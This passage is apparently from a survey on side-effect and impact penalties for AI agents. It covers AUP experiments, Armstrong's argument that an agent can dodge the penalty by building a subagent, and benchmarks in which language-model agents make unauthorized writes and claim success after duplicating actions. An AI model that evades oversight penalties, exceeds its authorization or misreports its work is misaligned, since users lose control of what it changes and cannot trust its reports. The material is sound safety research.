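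- **Pallet:** a pallet is moving toward a person, and the agent should not stop it.

The vase world tests for offsetting and the pallet world for interference, so an agent without a penalty passes both.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
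| AUP, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| AUP without planning | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The losses-only version of AUP differs from the full version only in ignoring gains, and it disables the switch, which is good evidence for the argument about gains. The comparison with relative reachability is weaker evidence about the two deviation measures, because that agent also used a different baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise inaction baseline and counted gains, and they attribute AUP's better results to those two choices.

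Counting gains isn't enough to protect the switch. An agent that skips one action can still disable the switch at the next step, so a one-step comparison barely detects the shutdown. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is running and the discount factor is 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and waiting one step is worth 249, so the penalty before scaling is 1 instead of 250. This is why the version without planning fails. The successful agents planned nine steps ahead and based the comparison on what would follow if they did nothing after the action.

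Each auxiliary goal in these tests assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, and the standard set had 30 goals. Turner and colleagues also tried smaller sets and found that five goals were enough to discourage side effects. They argue that if ability at one goal had little to do with ability at another, the designers would have had to draw an enormous number of random goals before getting one that discouraged side effects.

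The argument is persuasive for these worlds, where pushing a crate into a corner makes a large share of the states unreachable and so makes almost any random goal harder to achieve. It is less clear that damage to a small part of a large world would noticeably affect the agent's ability to achieve random goals. The result also depends on the discount factor. When it is low, the auxiliary values depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the penalty mainly discourages the agent from moving.

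### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which every cell is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes alive, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. These rules produce patterns that stay still, blink, travel or grow chaotically. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid and can create or destroy adjacent cells. The agent also freezes the cells next to it, so it can ruin a moving pattern just by walking past.

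The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. The green patterns around and between these don't affect the reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there without the agent. It uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how many cells would have to move, and how far, to turn one arrangement into the other, so moving a cell slightly counts for less than destroying it. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the side-effect score, and a perfect score is 0.

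Wainwright and Eckersley argue that a training penalty must not single out green cells, because the test measures effects on those cells, and researchers would learn nothing about side effects in general from an agent trained on the same measure.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to this setting. The gridworlds had dozens of states, and SafeLife has billions, so a table with a random reward for every state was out of the question. They produced a single auxiliary goal in stages:

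1. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. A neural network learned to compress each recorded image into one number from which a second network could roughly reconstruct the image. That number became the auxiliary reward.
3. The agent spent a million steps learning how to make the number as high as possible, which gave the Q-values for the penalty.
4. It then trained on the real task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

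The SafeLife paper dropped the scaling term and averaged the penalty over the auxiliary set. It also raised λ during training, where the gridworld paper had suggested lowering it. If the penalty is severe from the start, the agent doesn't have time to adapt and settles on doing nothing. Starting with a weak penalty avoids this, but the agent then trains under it for a long time and can do plenty of damage along the way.

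The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. Another agent had a penalty that counted the cells that differed from their starting values, which is a starting-state baseline with a very simple deviation measure. In the table, "static" means that nothing changes unless the agent acts, and percentages are relative to the unpenalized agent.

| Task | AUP: side effects | AUP: reward | Penalty on changed cells |
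|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, static, few green cells | 27.8% | Slightly higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns, static, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |
| Remove red cells, static | About 75% | About equal | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |

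In the task with random new cells, AUP also finished in 67% of the time, so it didn't avoid side effects just by doing less. With more green cells in a static world, it was slower, taking about 780 steps per episode compared with 472.

The 27.8% figure is the least reliable of these. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on that task alone and reused them for the others. When they reran the standard settings on the same task in a separate comparison of settings, AUP earned 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward with just over half its side effects. Results varied noticeably with the randomly generated levels. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on their training levels, usually a set of eight. Side effects tended to increase with more levels, but even the worst AUP configuration caused fewer than the unpenalized agent at each number of levels.

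### When cells change by themselves

The penalty on changed cells beat AUP on side effects in two of the three static tasks. In a static world, that penalty is very close to the hidden score, which counts changed green cells, and this makes the result less surprising. But the penalty reduced the agent's reward, because it was as large for moving a crate that the agent could push back as for destroying a pattern.

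AUP penalizes changes only slightly if the agent can easily reverse them, and Turner and colleagues prove a bound on this. If the auxiliary reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.97, as in SafeLife, the values of two states can differ by at most about 33. If the agent can get from either state to the other within five steps, the difference is at most 4.7.

The simpler penalty fails when there are spawners, objects that keep producing new yellow cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley had tried the same kind of penalty on a fixed set of test levels, with several values of λ. The task and green-damage scores below are fractions of the maximum, and all come from the task of removing red cells.

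| World | λ | Share of task completed | Damage to green cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Static | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Static | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| With spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| With spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| With spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the static world, the designers get a tolerable trade-off. With spawners, the penalty accumulates whatever the agent does, and the resulting noise obscures the task reward. The agent still reduced the penalty by suppressing the new cells, and with λ at 0.5, disturbance of the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91. In an otherwise empty region, the agents destroy the spawners rather than let them produce anything. This is the same kind of interference as in the sushi example, but this world contains far more for the agent to interfere with.

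Even a mild penalty (λ = 0.1) hurt performance in levels where the agent only had to find the exit through moving patterns. The agent got out 6.7% of the time, compared with 64% without the penalty, and damaged the green patterns about as much.

AUP avoids most of this because it uses the stepwise inaction baseline. It therefore seems to be the better penalty for worlds that change, while in static worlds the choice seems to depend on how much reward the designers are willing to give up.

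### How much depends on the auxiliary goal

Turner and colleagues found that random auxiliary goals were enough in the gridworlds, which is a good answer to the possible objection that the auxiliary set brings back the list of things to protect. In SafeLife, they also tried a cruder auxiliary reward, a random weighting of the pixels in a shrunken image, with no learned compression. In the task with spawners, it matched AUP's reward and removed 48% of the unpenalized agent's side effects. It achieved much less in the other tasks, and made no difference in the removal task.

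So the agent doesn't need a goal chosen by a person, but its side effects depend a good deal on how it encodes the world. Compressing the image into more numbers usually led to more side effects, probably because the resulting goals were harder to learn. Larger auxiliary sets had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and sets of more than two did poorly. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who had no explanation for it. They suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of most goals, so almost any single goal can stand in for the rest, but that doesn't explain why adding goals should increase side effects.

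They also suggest that the penalty may help the agent learn its task, since AUP learned faster than the unpenalized agent once its penalty was switched on. If so, some of the improvement in reward is unrelated to avoiding side effects. Until someone works out what affects the learned auxiliary values, it's hard to predict which damage the penalty would miss in a new environment. Because the auxiliary goal is computed from a compressed image, those values can only reflect information that the compression preserves, or things that affect the agent's ability to change that information.

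Designers could choose relevant goals instead of random ones. Turner and colleagues imagine training a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keeping the Q-values from each job. On its next job, the robot would be penalized for breaking vases or making a mess, even if no one had listed those harms. This seems more promising for a real factory, though someone has to choose the earlier jobs. In 2026, Overman and Bayati adapted the penalty to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*.

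### The subagent objection

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed the earlier low-impact penalty with Levinstein, noticed that this leaves out anything the agent builds. His *Appendix* describes a robot in a long corridor. Its task is to have a robot press a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the wall contain devices that let any robot teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to press a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting.

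The robot starts two moves from the nearest device. Getting closer would make it better at the auxiliary goal, and moving away would make it worse, so with a high enough λ it zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a device. The penalty has worked, since the robot does its task without becoming powerful.

Now suppose the first robot can build a second one, a subagent, from parts nearby. Building it doesn't change the auxiliary value, because the quickest way to the red button is still for the first robot to walk two moves and teleport. Once the subagent is running, the first robot takes the no-op forever, which is never penalized under the stepwise inaction baseline. The subagent goes straight to a device, teleports to the blue button and completes the task. This is the better plan if walking would have taken at least three turns longer than building the subagent.

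A powerful subagent could raise the first robot's auxiliary value by helping with the red button too. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) explains how the robot can prevent this. The robot programs the subagent to keep the auxiliary value exactly as it was for as long as the robot pursues the auxiliary goal, and to act freely otherwise. The Q-value is calculated as if the robot pursues that goal, so it stays the same. Because the robot never actually pursues it, the subagent is free to act.

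The subagent is one case of a more general problem. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by limiting its own abilities. In another of Armstrong's examples, a robot has to pass near a button and is penalized for being able to press it. If the robot first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can walk straight past without a penalty.

With the plain inaction baseline, the objection applies only to half of the penalty. Armstrong finds that an agent can use a subagent to avoid the penalty for gaining ability, but not the penalty for losing it. A robot that gives its only pair of legs to an independent subagent, for example, is penalized because it can no longer reach the button itself. However, AUP relies on the penalty for gains to protect the off-switch.

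Naiff and Goel draw the same distinction, and note that subagents therefore don't directly break measures such as relative reachability. But they see an indirect problem, because a sufficiently powerful agent could do enormous damage and still keep all its own options open. They add that the agent may not need to build a subagent, since it could persuade a person to act for it.

In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner called this kind of mismatch between measured and actual power the main open problem in impact measurement. Turner thought it might come from a fixable design choice, and later proposed using the agent's own task as the only auxiliary goal. A subagent that made the agent much better at its task would then increase the penalty. Armstrong replied that the no-op would still incur no penalty once the subagent existed. The change would also defeat much of the penalty's original purpose,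 because breaking a vase irrelevant to the task would no longer affect it.

None of the agents in the gridworlds or in SafeLife could build another agent, so the experiments don't test the objection. It matters most for agents that can write and start other programs. A penalty that counts only the agent's own abilities looks inadequate for them.

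## When an agent should undo its own effects

With the stepwise inaction baseline, Armstrong's robot could stand still without penalty while its subagent did the work. An agent also incurs no penalty while a process it started keeps running, because one step later the process has become part of the default. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an agent that has to go to the shop. It must open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent should therefore undo its own action by closing the door behind it.

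### The door, step by step

A penalty that measures effects only one step ahead can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Turner and colleagues addressed this by adding inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing more. The penalty compares a rollout from the state after the agent's action with one from the state after a no-op. The vase breaks in the first and stays whole in the second, so the agent is penalized as soon as it lets go.

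That agent can avoid the penalty by holding on to the vase, but an agent with an errand has to open the door. Suppose the deviation measure depends only on the vase and equals 1 whenever the vase ends up broken in the agent's world but whole in the baseline.

| What the agent does | Stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door | Pays 1, because the vase will break if the agent now does nothing | Pays 0, because the vase is still whole |
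| Then leaves the door open | Pays 0, because the vase would now break anyway | Pays 1 at every step after the vase breaks |
| Or closes the door | Pays 0 | Pays 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent gets a penalty of 1 whether or not it closes the door. Closing it takes an extra step, so the agent walks away and the vase breaks. If the measure also counts gains, as AUP does, closing the door adds another penalty of 1, because the vase would now break by default. The inaction baseline always compares the outcome with one where the agent stayed at home, so the agent avoids the whole penalty by closing the door.

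*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting on LessWrong as Vika, 2020) added a more alarming case. An agent is driving along a straight road, and once it has accelerated, the car keeps its speed unless the agent acts. The light ahead is red and a pedestrian is crossing. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, which it has to do to get anywhere, and receives no further penalty for running the pedestrian over. Stopping would probably add a penalty. Armstrong replied that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time, because it counts an accident before the agent sets it in motion but not afterwards.

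In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues presented the stepwise baseline as a way to prevent offsetting. A year later, Krakovna recommended the inaction baseline because of effects like these.

Part of the problem is the rollouts, which simulate the agent never acting again. Lindner and colleagues point out that such a simulation gives the wrong assessment of any series of actions. For instance, a robot that jumps can't prepare its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead, so that an agent whose policy was to close the door would incur no penalty for opening it. This improvement may not last if the agent replans at each step, because it can open the door while planning to close it and then find, once outside, that dropping the plan carries no penalty.

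### Tasks that may come later

The 2020 paper derives its penalty from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. It treats the current task as the first of two. In the second, the agent has to reach a goal state *i*, which the researchers draw at random from all possible states, and it earns 1 on arrival. If the agent would need N_i(s) steps from its present state *s*, that future task is worth

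V_i(s) = E[ γ^N_i(s) ]

In addition to its task reward, the agent receives an auxiliary reward equal to the average of these values times a weight β. Once it has broken the only vase, every future task that needs a whole vase has a value of 0.

On its own, this reward makes the agent hoard options. It would take food away from a person because some future task might involve the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent, which starts the future task from wherever the default policy (such as doing nothing) would have led by now. The real agent earns the reward only when both have arrived:

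V_i(s, s′) = E[ γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′)) ]

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs five steps to complete the task. The task is then worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, to the real agent, whether it needs five steps or only two. If the real agent has made the task harder and now needs eight steps, the task is worth about 0.43. If the person would have eaten the food by default, the reference agent never completes the task, so the task is worth 0 whatever the real agent does, and the real agent has no reason to save the food. In a deterministic world (one without chance events), the incentives are the same as those of relative reachability.

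This setup let the researchers formally define interference, which earlier work had described only in words. They remove the task reward, leaving only the auxiliary reward, and write W_π for the discounted total that a policy π collects from the starting state. An interference incentive exists if some policy collects more than the default policy, which an agent without a task should never be able to do.

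Their smallest example has two states. The default policy moves the agent from the first to the second, with no way back, and the alternative is to stay put. Without the reference agent, staying pays whenever

F(first) > (1 − γ) · F(second)

where F is the probability that the future task has its goal in that state. With γ at 0.9, the agent interferes unless the second state is at least ten times as likely to be the goal. With the reference agent, interference never pays in a deterministic world. The proof is short: max(N, N′) is never smaller than N′, so no policy can collect more than the default policy does.

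The proof does not extend to worlds with chance events. In those worlds, the researchers would like the default policy to be best for each possible outcome of chance, but they don't know how to arrange this outside a simulator. The same difficulty arises with the diner who may or may not come in for the sushi.

In gridworlds, an agent that computed these values exactly caused no interference and no side effects. A version meant for larger worlds, which estimated the values with a small neural network, was less reliable. In the largest puzzle, it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the auxiliary reward. None of these worlds contained a delayed effect like the door's, so the case for the inaction baseline relies on the worked example. The definition of interference doesn't cover offsetting either, because it describes an agent that has no task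 and so no completed work to undo.

### Undoing the means and undoing the result

The inaction baseline that makes the agent close the door also makes it put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the effect is part of the objective. Lindner and colleagues generalize this into a rule that an agent should undo changes that were only a means to finishing its task, such as the open door, but leave alone the consequences of finishing it, such as an unbroken vase. The stepwise baseline discourages both kinds of undoing and the inaction baseline encourages both, so neither follows the rule.

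Krakovna and colleagues propose to keep the inaction baseline and use the task reward to cover what the baseline doesn't, by rewarding the agent in every state where the task is finished. They consider this reasonable to ask of designers, who have to describe what the agent should achieve even though they can't list everything it should avoid.

Lindner and colleagues have three objections. First, finished states can have side effects, and a reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be high enough to make it ignore that damage. Second, some tasks, such as keeping a floor clean, have no finished state because the agent earns its reward bit by bit. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a new reason to resist being shut down. At 1 point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, staying switched on is worth up to 100 points, whereas an agent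 that received a single reward on completion would lose nothing by being shut down. This last objection seems the most serious, since AUP penalizes gains specifically to stop agents from disabling their off-switches.

For cases where nobody can write such a reward, Vika's post also suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a reward. Once the agent has been rewarded for rescuing the vase, the default is a vase off the belt, so putting it back counts as a new deviation. On the way to the shop, the agent hasn't yet received a reward. Its actions are still compared with staying at home, so it closes the door.

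This method gives the right answer in both examples without rewarding the agent for staying switched on. But it works only if the agent is rewarded for real accomplishments. Designers often add small intermediate rewards to help an agent learn, and a small reward for stepping outside would make the open door part of the default. The method also needs rollouts at each restart and at the end, so that the agent can't collect its reward just before delayed damage occurs. The post reports no test of the method.

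Lindner and colleagues prefer to identify the task's consequences directly, using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The consequences of reaching the goal are the events that depend on it. The baseline would protect those and allow the agent to undo anything else. The vase's survival depends on taking it off the belt, so the agent would not undo that effect. The open door comes before the shop in the graph, so the agent may close it. The researchers propose this method only for tasks with a definite goal state, and someone has to supply the graph. The method would also seem to protect the task's harmful consequences, not just the welcome ones.

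*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines which outcomes an agent intends and which are accidental side effects, based on the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect. This definition separates the broken vase, which the agent had no use for, from the open door. However, it can't replace the graph, because it counts every useful intermediate step as intended and so puts the open door in the same class as the arrival at the shop. An agent following a rule against undoing intended outcomes would leave the door open.

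### Changes that people have come to rely on

The rule about means and results doesn't account for time. Naiff and Goel argue that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people or other agents may have made decisions based on it. A robot might lay planks across a stream to carry building materials. If it removes them the same evening, nobody minds. Five years later, people may have built houses on the far bank. The rule still allows the robot to remove the planks, because they were only ever a means, and the inaction baseline still gives it a reason to, because the comparison world has no planks.

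Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans τ steps ahead and compares its plan with doing nothing over the same period. Within that window, it has a reason to clean up after itself, such as by closing a door it opened. After the window, its earlier effects are part of the baseline, so it has no reason to undo them. Naiff and Goel accept that the agent will undo some things it shouldn't within the window, because they think this is less harmful when the change is recent. They also accept that the penalty will miss damage that appears only after the window ends.

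The compromise seems sensible for household errands. It's less clear how designers would choose τ in general, since people start relying on some changes within minutes and never rely on others.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

All of these proposals need a default, and inaction is a terrible one for some tasks. If an agent driving a car around a bend takes the no-op, the car leaves the road. Lindner and colleagues consider this a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, because at every step it starts from a car that is already moving.

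Rollouts don't help much here. If a single turn of the wheel isn't enough to get around the bend, the car crashes in both simulations whatever the agent has just done, so the penalty hardly distinguishes careful driving from reckless driving.

Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline only has to represent what happens by default. It doesn't have to be safe, because it is used to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. If nobody had deployed the agent and someone had died, that death would not be part of the agent's impact. This defense is reasonable when an agent comes across an accident already in progress, but it is less convincing for the driver, since the passenger is in a moving car only because the agent was supposed to drive it.

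Other defaults are available:

- Turner, in a comment on Vika's post, suggested training a simple policy to represent what normally happens and penalizing departures from that.
- Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on AI alignment, used an agent that always hands control to a human, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes. Kosoy's baseline is the expected performance of such an agent, but the same policy could serve as a default for measuring side effects.
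- *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a scheme for pricing the risks that AI agents create, has a contract specify the default action for each situation in advance. The operator can't choose it after seeing the price, which would otherwise allow a choice of whichever default made the agent's impact look smallest.

The contract is a useful idea when the party that pays for impact also helps decide how to measure it. Someone still has to decide what a car should do by default on a bend, and there is no general method for choosing such defaults.

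### Worlds in which every action looks large

In a chaotic world, a tiny disturbance eventually changes almost everything. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger slightly alters the weather, which delays a conception by a few seconds, so a different person is born. An agent that could trace such effects would find that every action has enormously different results from inaction.

How much this matters depends on which actions the world is sensitive to. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, which an agent uses for most tasks, from atypical ones. A severe penalty does little harm to ordinary work if only an atypical action, such as firing a weapon, has chaotic consequences, but the agent can hardly work at all if moving has them. Describing the world more coarsely, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, doesn't fully solve this, because coarse variables can also be chaotic,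 including weather measurements such as their example, the air pressure in Dhaka.

An agent's options may be more stable than states. The weather can differ between two futures without changing whether there is a vase. If an auxiliary goal rewards having vases, breaking one makes that goal harder to achieve whatever the weather. This is a good argument for measuring attainable goals instead of distances between states, provided that the goals concern things like vases. A random goal defined over the positions of air molecules would reintroduce all the noise. Options can also be too stable. In another comment on Vika's post, Turner remarked that a vase breaking on the other side of the planet would never affect the agent's attainable values.

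Lindner and colleagues prefer to compare probabilities, following Armstrong and Levinstein. Current baselines are single trajectories, and in a chaotic world any two trajectories soon diverge. The penalty would instead compare the chance of each outcome given the agent's actions with its chance given the baseline's actions, averaging over all outside disturbances. A storm with a 30% chance of arriving next month whether or not a robot crosses the room would add nothing to the penalty, but raising the vase's chance of being broken from 1% to 99% would add a lot. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no one who had turned this into a working method.

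Comparing probabilities conflicts with what Krakovna and colleagues wanted for worlds with chance events. To avoid interference, they would compare the result of the agent's actions with one particular way that chance could have turned out, whereas comparing probabilities averages over all of them. In one of their examples, a person who walks into a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. An agent could stop the person every time and then break the vase itself in 10% of cases, and the probability of a broken vase would be the same. Averaging therefore removes the noise of chaos but also hides some interference.

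### Attempts since 2020

No later work seems to have produced a tested baseline that permits wanted undoing and prevents unwanted undoing. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) tried to derive the penalty from first principles. Their agent has probability *p* of learning its true goal at each step. Until then, it balances the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue whatever goal it turns out to have. The resulting formula resembles AUP with a penalty weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about 0.11 if *p* is 10%.

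The formula's default policy contributes the same amount whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which plan is best. Without a filter of that kind, the agent should close the door and leave the rescued vase alone, because a broken vase is useful for fewer goals. For the same reason, it should take the sushi before the person can eat it. Turner and colleagues conclude that choosing a baseline "remains more of an art than a science". When they gave ordinary AUP a new random goal after ten steps, it did better than an agent without a penalty for 78% of the goals in the crate world, but for only 49% in the world with a pacing person. They couldn't explain the difference.

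Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, proved that the size of their penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. According to Naiff and Goel, the penalty compares the agent's distance from the baseline at each step with its distance one step earlier. The total penalty rises when the agent moves away from the baseline and falls by the same amount, apart from discounting, when it returns. Opening and closing a door therefore adds almost no penalty overall, as the shopping trip requires. With an inaction baseline, though, the agent would also cancel its earlier penalty by returning the vase to the belt.

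More recent methods mostly don't address this question. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline because it doesn't penalize the same action repeatedly and never penalizes inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* generalizes AUP by allowing other scoring functions and adjusting the penalty weight, neither of which concerns the baseline. The pricing scheme in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* exempts any change that the agent can reverse by itself, instantly and at no cost. Opening the front door seems to qualify, even if the agent then leaves for the shop without closing it.

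## Language-model agents that change more than they were allowed to

A language-model agent is a language model that calls tools (functions for jobs such as sending an email or deleting a file) and uses each result to choose its next step. Most of the things it can damage are records, so a program can copy them before and after a run and list every difference. Researchers then don't have to estimate which states have become unreachable, but they still have to decide which differences are side effects. In 2026, several groups made that decision by comparing the changes with what the user had authorized.

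### Subtracting the authorized changes

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, built working copies of four office services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and wrote 224 tasks for them. Their program copies all the data tables before and after each run and computes a state difference, which has three parts:

- **Added:** records that exist only afterwards.
- **Deleted:** records that existed only before.
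- **Modified:** records with the same identifier but different contents.

In one task, the user has two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, and the agent has to delete the misfiled copy and tag the other. Suppose it does both but also renames a folder. The state difference then contains three changes, but the task's specification accounts for only two. The folder's new name counts as a side effect, so the agent scores zero on the task, which in the penalty formula corresponds to a penalty equal to the whole reward. Only fields that the specification marks as ignored, such as timestamps, may change freely.

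Nine models scored between 38 and 88 out of 100. The scores combine unfinished work with side effects, so they don't show how often either occurred.

### SABENCH

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the two separately. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets (records of problems that staff are working on). Instead of comparing snapshots, the program reads the log of the agent's tool calls and extracts every successful write, meaning any call that changes data or sends a message. Then

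collateral damage = writes made − writes authorized

A separate check replays the writes on the original data to see whether the agent achieved the goal.

In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent complaint about an API timeout. The inbox contains one such email, and a linked internal ticket describes the same problem. The possible writes fall on either side of the boundary:

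- **Replying to the client's email:** authorized, because the user asked for it.
- **Marking that email as read:** authorized as bookkeeping that goes with the reply.
- **Adding a comment to the linked ticket:** not authorized.

Four of the 11 models replied and also commented on the ticket, so they met the goal but caused collateral damage. Many offices might welcome the comment, but SABENCH measures only whether the agent stayed within its permission, not whether the comment did harm.

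Each task has one of four traps.

| Trap | Example | Runs with collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The user wants Alice's "Q3 Plan" email forwarded, but there are two | 38.8% |
| Overreach | A customer's email has a linked ticket, and the agent edits both | 11.0% |
| Mis-targeting | The agent answers a look-alike email from another sender | 7.8% |
| Cascade | The agent moves a meeting and sends outside partners invitations that nobody requested | 6.5% |

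The tasks also vary in how the target relates to other records. The rate was about 21% or 22% when the target belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, compared with 9.4% when it stood alone.

Overall, 15.2% of the 2,211 runs caused collateral damage, including 12.8% of those that met the goal. The second figure is easy to misread. In an ambiguous task the agent should ask a question before doing anything, so there is no goal to check, and every run counts as having met it. An agent that guesses and forwards the wrong email therefore counts as successful. The published counts allow a breakdown:

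| Runs | Number | With collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous tasks | 495 | 38.8% |
| Unambiguous tasks | 1,716 | 8.4% |
| Unambiguous tasks, goal met | 1,477 | 4.1% |
| Unambiguous tasks, goal missed | 239 | About 36% |

On unambiguous tasks, more than half of the damaging runs also failed the task, so an ordinary success test would at least have marked them as failures. The remaining 4.1% is the better estimate of what such a test misses.

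The comparison between models is stronger evidence for measuring side effects separately from goal completion. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek caused collateral damage in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.5%, perhaps partly because it did less. It asked a question and changed nothing on 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks, more often than any other model.

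Instructions can produce the same trade-off. On 115 of the tasks, the researchers told three models to stop and ask before writing to anyone outside or to a target the user hadn't named. GPT-5.4's rate of collateral damage fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but its success rate fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. The other two models showed a similar pattern. The effect seems similar to that of raising the penalty weight.

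### Loopholes in two checkers

Many older benchmarks also use programs to check the final data. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether two of these programs detect unrequested changes. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses ServiceNow, a business platform that agents operate through a browser. Abrich edited correct solutions by hand and ran them through the original checkers. A separate inspection of the data confirmed what each edit had changed.

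In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two. The run still passed because the checker matches requests to expected payments by recipient, which merges the duplicates into one entry, and it never counts the requests.

Abrich repeated the last write in 16 types of task. The repeat added something to the data in five of them, and the checker missed the addition in two of those. With a count added to the tests, the checker caught both without rejecting any correct solution.

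SABENCH seems to have a similar gap. It compares *sets* of writes and describes each write by its action and target but not its text. An agent that answers the same customer twice would therefore count as having made one authorized write.

To catch extra changes, WorkArena runs a script in the web page that sets a flag if the agent edits a form field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the checker reads it. All 36 valid runs in which the agent edited an extra field passed. Running the checker after every entry helped, but the checker still missed all eight runs in which the agent filled in an extra text or reference field last. Storing the flag outside the page fixed this.

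Both checkers were much better at detecting unfinished or incorrect work. They rejected 252 of 261 runs with a planted omission or error, and the other nine omissions were harmless. But Abrich read the checkers' code before choosing the edits, so the study shows that the gaps exist but doesn't measure how often agents make changes that the checkers miss.

A more general fix is to compare all the final data with a correct end state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business cases, which catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. This is harder when a task has several acceptable end states.

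### When an agent can't tell whether it acted

Duplicates also arise without any planted edit. Suppose an agent tries to publish an announcement and the service doesn't respond in time. The post may have failed, gone through, or been delayed. The agent checks the page 30 seconds later, finds nothing, and posts again. After 90 seconds, the original request arrives, resulting in two announcements.

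Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, created such situations in LIMBO, a simulation of six services. Across 25,930 runs, a program compared the agents' work with a ledger of everything the services had carried out. The six strongest models had the following rates of duplication:

- 0.5% when the action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, because the agents checked before trying again.
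- 56% when the request was still on its way.
- 74% when the network delivered a single request twice.

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

More careful checking can't solve the problem of late requests. Li proves this by comparing a lost request with a slow one. Until the slow request arrives, every check gives the same result in both cases, so an agent that eventually retries the lost request will also retry the slow one if the delay is long enough. Waiting before retrying avoids this only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

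The better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out only one request with a given label, so a retry doesn't repeat the action. When Li made keys available for every action, the duplication rate fell from 28% to 4%. Penalizing duplicates during training would be a poor substitute, because an agent without a key could avoid them only by leaving some work undone or asking a person for help.

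### Permission as the reference

Computing a state difference requires a copy of the old data, but only to find what changed. A change counts against the agent if it isn't on the list of authorized changes. This doesn't require predicting what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so nobody has to simulate an idle agent or choose a safe default for it.

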